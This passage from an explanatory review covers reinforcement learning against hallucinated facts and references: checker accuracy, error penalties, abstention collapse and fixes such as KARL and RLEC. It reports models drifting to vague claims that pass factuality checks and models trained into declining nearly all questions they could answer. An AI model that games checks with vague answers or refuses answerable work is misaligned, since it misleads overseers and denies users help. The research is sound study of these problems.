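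The double weight on fakes amounts to a λ of only 0.5, because a fake reference scores 1 point less than citing nothing, while a real one scores 2 points more. The reward is also an average, so adding a reference raises it only if that reference is more likely to be real than the others in the answer. In theory, a model would do best by citing only the paper it is surest of.

Goyal trained the model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. The share of fabricated references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% after 750 training steps, then rose to 79.7%. The drop came mainly from citing more real papers. The average answer went from about 1.1 real references to 1.8, while the number of fabricated ones fell only from 6.2 to 5.9.

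Even at its best, the model averaged a reward of −1.31, worse than the −1 for citing nothing. It could easily have gained reward by dropping all references, but the average number of references per answer rose slightly. The model probably produced too few answers without references for training to reinforce them. More training, or a starting model that sometimes abstains, might have led to a very different result.

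Part of the measured improvement may also come from how the checker treats DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers. If a DOI leads to a different paper, the checker rejects the reference, even if the title is real. Without a DOI, the checker searches by title and author. During training, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. Some references may therefore have passed only because the model had stopped adding wrong DOIs to real papers.

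The reward depends on whether a cited paper exists, not on whether it is relevant. After training, the model mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* more often (89 times, up from 68) and relied more on famous papers. This helped on common topics, but on a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, while the original model had cited a study on exactly the right subject.

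The project is too small to show how well the method could work. It used two sizes of one model family and a single random seed, and Goyal chose the best training step using the same 40 questions used to measure the main result. Without this training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fabricated 68.5% of its references, so using a larger model helped about twice as much as the training did.

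### How accurate are the checkers?

Goyal's checker made far fewer mistakes than a rater who doesn't look references up. On 47 references whose status Goyal knew, it accepted no fakes (d = 100%) and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones (f ≈ 8%). But the 100% is based on at most 12 fakes, since the checker accepted 35 of the references. A checker that misses a fifth of all fakes would still catch 12 in a row about 7% of the time.

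The checker also accepts loose matches. Its score combines the similarity of the title, authors and journal with a bonus of 40 points for the right year, and a reference needs 70 points to pass. A reference with a title similarity of 75 out of 100 and the right year would get 90 points even if all its authors were wrong. This reward would therefore do little to stop models from inventing co-authors for real papers, which they often do.

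Stricter matching creates the opposite problem. In the ten-model audit of citations, nearly all the narrow failures that the researchers rechecked were real papers.

Checking ordinary prose is less reliable. Tian and colleagues had crowdworkers use the relevant Wikipedia article to count the facts and errors in answers Llama 1 7B gave before and after checker-based training. The table gives the share of facts they judged correct.

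| Answers | Crowdworkers | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 58.2% | 66.9% |
| Biographies, after training | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Medical answers, before training | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| Medical answers, after training | 83.8% | 80.6% |

The crowdworkers and FActScore both found large improvements, so the model hadn't merely learned to exploit FActScore. But the medical gain was 17.6 points according to the crowdworkers and 27.2 according to FActScore. Neither is a reliable standard, because the crowdworkers may have missed errors and FActScore may have rejected true medical claims that the article didn't mention.

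Averages like these can't give a checker's d or f either, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human scores. This shows that the model ranks answers much as people do, but not how many false claims it misses.

A checker may also make the same mistakes as the policy, especially if it works from memory. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) had Llama models judge their own claims without consulting any source, and found them overconfident. Training the models to judge answers to questions with known solutions made their verdicts more useful, and the resulting policies scored about 12 points higher on one TruthfulQA measure. But confidence tuning cannot help a model catch an error that it still rates as very likely true, so this kind of check would probably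 have passed GPT-4's invented operations research textbook.

Outside documents reduce this danger. Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model which judges itself could approve its own errors. But when the judge could consult Wikipedia passages, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better as its own judge (68.6%) than with any of three fixed judges (66.3% to 67.9%). A larger model from another family did the final grading. The choice of judge had a greater effect on how much the policy wrote. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite as the judge, the number of true statements per biography fell from about 18 to 6, although the factuality score still rose.

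### Claims that remain uncheckable

Every checker needs a rule for claims when it finds no evidence for or against them. FActScore counts these claims as false, and RLFH labels them "vague" rather than false but still penalises them. The all-or-nothing reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues doesn't penalise them, because it penalises only claims that a retrieved page contradicts.

Whether a checker catches invented references depends almost entirely on this rule. No web page exists to show that a made-up paper isn't real, so a checker that looks for contradictions will usually miss it. A checker that requires a matching record will catch it, but will also reject real papers that are missing from the database. Goyal's checker had trouble with conference proceedings and with preprints that had no journal version.

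Suppose a database contains 90% of real papers and no fake ones. Requiring every citation to match an entry would flag all fabricated citations (d = 100%) and 10% of real ones (f = 10%). At λ = 3, this raises the confidence threshold for citing from 0.75 to 0.83, and at λ = 9 the model does best by never citing anything. In a field where the database has only half the literature, never citing becomes the best policy at λ = 1. Training with a database that covers local history or non-English research poorly would therefore teach a model to avoid those subjects, however well it knew them.

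Researchers have mostly dealt with missing evidence by leaving out questions that are hard to find evidence for. Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with a Wikipedia page, RLFH used the same restriction, and Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped any question for which they retrieved fewer than three documents. This reduces false alarms, but it also removes many of the obscure subjects that models are most likely to invent things about.

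A model may still apply what it learned to subjects the checker never covered. Training with RLFH on trivia questions also reduced errors in biographies. After training with the all-or-nothing reward, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. But both tests used questions with recorded answers, so they can't show how the models behave when no answer is on record.

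Other claims would be hard to check even with a bigger database. A program looking for misattributed citations faces the same obstacles as a human rater, including lack of access to the full text. One counterexample can refute the claim that no trial has tested naps in people over 80, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove it. A statement like "sleep affects memory in complex ways" will pass almost any check because it is so vague. Models rewarded for the share of their claims that were supported drifted towards statements of that kind, which only a judge of usefulness would mark down.

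## What is lost when errors are punished harder?

Even when every claim is judged correctly, raising λ, the penalty for an error, reduces errors but also leads the model to decline questions it could have answered and make vaguer claims. In some training runs, the model stops answering altogether.

### Counting three outcomes

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, and the shares of these three outcomes add up to 100%. A hallucination rate is usually just the share of wrong answers, so it can fall either because the model answers more questions correctly or because it abstains more often.

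In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions and then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One method, R-Tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the example answer with "I don't know" if none of the 256 was right, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples. Their own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

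| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% | 16% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% | 73% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 13% |
| A program that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | None given |

Of the three real models, the one trained with R-Tuning had the lowest hallucination rate but was by far the worst. Abstaining lowers this rate, which is zero for the program that always abstains. The R-Tuning model declined nine problems in ten, although the untrained model could solve most of them, and nearly three quarters of its remaining answers were wrong.

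### What each avoided error costs

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while training Llama 3.1 8B on questions that came with retrieved documents. Correct answers always scored 1 and wrong answers −1, so raising the reward for abstaining is equivalent to raising λ. The first row comes from a version that scored abstentions as errors.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
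|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising λ to 1 removed 20 wrong answers per hundred questions but also lost about 4 correct ones. Raising it from 1 to 3 lost another 6 correct answers and removed fewer than 4 wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but they judge the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which sets λ to 1. For a user who loses three times as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer, the last row is better, with 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6 for the neutral reward.

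These questions have short answers, so a cautious model can usually only abstain. In a longer answer it can also be vaguer, as models were when researchers rewarded them for the share of supported claims. Suppose a model is 70% sure of the year a book came out and 95% sure of the decade, and that a grader gives half a point for the right decade. With an error penalty of λ = 0.5, naming the year earns 0.55 points on average and naming the decade earns 0.45. At λ = 3, naming the year loses 0.2 points on average, while naming the decade still earns about 0.33. The model then scores better by answering "the 1980s", even though the year it withholds is probably correct.

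Two models can respond very differently to the same penalty. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. Each cell shows the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
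|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, and without the fifth option, Qwen answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. At the highest reward for abstaining, its wrong answers fell to 10.3% and it abstained on 41%. For every hundred questions, it gave about 20 fewer correct answers and 22 fewer wrong ones, which is a reasonable trade if errors matter at least as much as correct answers. Over the same range of rewards, Granite went from never abstaining to abstaining on every question. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance can't explain a change as large as Granite's.

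On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite failed in the opposite way. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of the problems. Training sampled eight answers per problem, so at that rate only about one set of eight in 400 would contain an abstention to reward. After training, the model got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Per 100 problems, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than the model that never abstained, which is worthwhile only if λ is about 4 or more.

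### How a model learns never to answer

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse into abstention under GRPO, a training method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Suppose λ is 1, so that a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0, and a model responds to a hard question with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here. Each abstention then scores +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so training makes abstaining more likely. When a group contains both abstentions and wrong answers but no correct answer, GRPO always favours abstaining, however small the difference in reward.

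Early in training, such groups dominate what the model learns about abstaining. The model abstains more often, so it has fewer chances to hit on a correct answer. Once all eight samples are abstentions, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero and learning stops. Gao, Huang and colleagues call this the abstention trap. In their runs on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B quickly reached 100% abstention with small batches of 64.

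Failure on hard questions can also make a model stop answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, attribute this to the parameters that different questions share. Suppose λ is 3 and the model gets 95% right on the easy half of the training questions and 20% right on the hard half. On average, answering earns 0.8 points on an easy question and loses 2.2 on a hard one, so answering everything loses 0.7 per question. If the model could adjust to each question separately, it would learn to answer the easy half and decline the rest. But when one shared tendency to answer affects both halves, training reduces that tendency on the easy questions too.

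The penalty for moving away from the starting model ought to prevent this, but it fails when it is most needed. Let p be the probability that the model answers, v its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and v₀ the log-odds before training. If answering earns m points on average, the push on v is

p(1 − p) × (m − β(v − v₀))

The term with β pulls the model back towards its starting point, but the factor p(1 − p) multiplies the whole expression. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. As the model stops answering, the effect of the reward for answering and the pull towards the starting point therefore both weaken. The average training reward still rises from −0.7 towards zero, so a developer watching it would think the model was improving.

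Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mixture on which answering everything lost points. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions it could answer fell from almost 100% to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the model kept answering. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also almost stopped answering within ten steps, and it recovered after about 6,000 more. These runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that division can't be the whole cause of the collapse in answering.

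The theory predicts collapse only when a model's accuracy is below the confidence threshold that λ implies, and the medical exam results fit this well. Granite got 46.8% right before training, and it stopped answering most questions once the threshold reached 50%. Qwen got 67.5% right, and its threshold never went above 65%. But accuracy below the threshold doesn't guarantee collapse. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests without retrieved documents, a Qwen model started with accuracy well below the threshold and still answered a third of the questions after training. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because it used a λ of only 1 and probably trained on questions where answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

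Even a small reward for abstaining can stop a model from learning its task. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so to maximise its score the model should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. It abstained on 99.9% of the questions. The same training with no reward for abstaining had produced a model that got 49% right. Early in training, the model probably searched so badly that abstaining earned more than answering, so it began to abstain and stopped getting the practice it needed to improve.

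### Repairs

The simplest precaution is to teach the task before rewarding abstention. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 5,000 examples of successful searching, after which the same kind of fixed reward for abstaining no longer made it collapse. They then set a separate reward for each question, giving less for abstaining on questions that an earlier version of the model had often answered correctly, and cut the reward when refusals became too common. This model answered 53% of the questions correctly and 28% wrongly, compared with 49% correctly and 27% wrongly under a fixed reward of 0.2. The tailored reward therefore added about four correct answers and less than one error per hundred questions.

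KARL's repair also separates learning to answer from learning to abstain. In the first stage, only correct answers earn a reward on half the training questions, so a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions does not change the model. The other half use a reward that depends on the group. If at least one sampled answer is right, abstaining is penalised as much as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns a full point. The second stage uses this group-dependent reward for every question. The table shows results on Natural Questions.

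| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5 7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

KARL clearly prevents excessive abstention, but it does so partly by using a lower penalty for errors. Compared with TruthRL's reward, it gave Qwen 14 more correct answers per hundred questions and 19 more wrong ones, which is a net loss if λ is 1. This is probably due to its rule for which questions count as answerable. If a model gets a question right one time in five, 83% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one correct answer, and the reward then discourages abstaining even though the model usually gets the question wrong.

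Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns points for being correct, plus

1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. The extra points for correctness are essential. Without them, a model with a 30% chance of being right could earn a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence.

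In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, this training gave 98% coverage (the share of questions answered) and 94% accuracy. The researchers used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so they haven't shown that a model can learn to report its confidence reliably in words.

### One model for several penalties

A confidence report lets a developer change the threshold without retraining. Another option is to state the threshold in the question and train the model to follow it. An earlier attempt at this produced a model that behaved the same way at every threshold, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, from October 2026, explains why. In the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 makes both the average and the standard deviation nine times as large. GRPO subtracts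 the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the pushes are still +1.73 for abstentions and −0.58 for wrong answers. The size of the penalty makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups are rare.

The method in that paper, RLEC, leaves out the division. A 90% target requires a penalty of 9 and a 99% target a penalty of 99, so without the division, questions with the highest targets would outweigh the rest. To prevent this, RLEC multiplies all three rewards for a target t by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change which choice is best, because it scales the rewards equally.

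A single 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method abstained more often as the stated target rose. Between targets of 10% and 90%, its abstention rate across eight test sets rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, the model responded to differences of only one percentage point in the target.

The model did much worse at recalling obscure facts, the tested task most similar to recalling references. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, its accuracy was 38 points below the target on average, and it scored lower than a program that always abstains. A 30-billion-parameter version did no better on this set.

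The stated threshold has little effect on models without such training. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, from November 2026, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less often. Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence in the answer, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one.

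The prompts stated the threshold, so the models didn't have to work it out from a penalty. In a separate test, the researcher also told them how likely their answer was to be right, and their decisions still barely followed the threshold. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) found similar behaviour in models that interpret images. Three of them answered at least 98% of the questions whether the instructions called for 25% or 80% confidence. All of these are fairly small open models, but the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stakes rose.

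In the November test, the researcher also tried to train the behaviour by imitation, using two thresholds. The model learned to abstain on 99% of questions at an unseen threshold of 75%, but it answered over 90% of them when the researcher added "Keep your reply to a few words". An instruction unrelated to risk can therefore undo the model's caution, and developers who report only an abstention rate would miss this.

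### Who should set the penalty?

The right λ depends on what the user will do with the answer. Suppose a real precedent saves a lawyer an hour. If the lawyer looks up every case and needs five minutes to discard a fake, λ is 5/60, or about 0.08, and any case with more than an 8% chance of being real is worth seeing. If the lawyer files the brief unchecked, values an hour at $300 and faces a $5,000 fine for a fake, λ is about 17 and the threshold rises to about 94%. Someone brainstorming company names may want to see every name the model can generate.

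Kalai and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They note that OpenAI's guidance ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but did not specify how much better each was than the next.

If a developer fixes one λ for everyone, the model will suit some users poorly. Suppose half of them want a λ of 0.5 and the other half want 9. The best single compromise is the average, 4.75, which puts the threshold at 83%. The first group then loses answers with a 60% chance of being right, each worth an average of 0.4 points to them. The second group gets answers with an 85% chance of being right, each of which lowers their score by an average of half a point. This is the best argument for letting users, or the companies that build on a model, set the threshold.

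One good reason not to leave the choice entirely to users is that errors can also harm people who didn't choose the setting. An invented precedent, for example, wastes the court's time and can harm the lawyer's client. A developer could reasonably set a minimum λ for legal or medical questions and let users raise it. Caution may also disadvantage some users more than others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that models know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so rewarding abstention where a model is weak could mean that people who ask about these subjects repeatedly get the answer "not enough information".

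Users also probably don't reward models for admitting that they don't know. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study marked refusals down more than factual errors, though people may be kinder to an honest "I don't know" that comes with a suggestion of where to look. Users also notice abstentions more easily than errors, so a developer who sets the error penalty λ from their ratings will tend to set it lower than the same users would if they could see every mistake.
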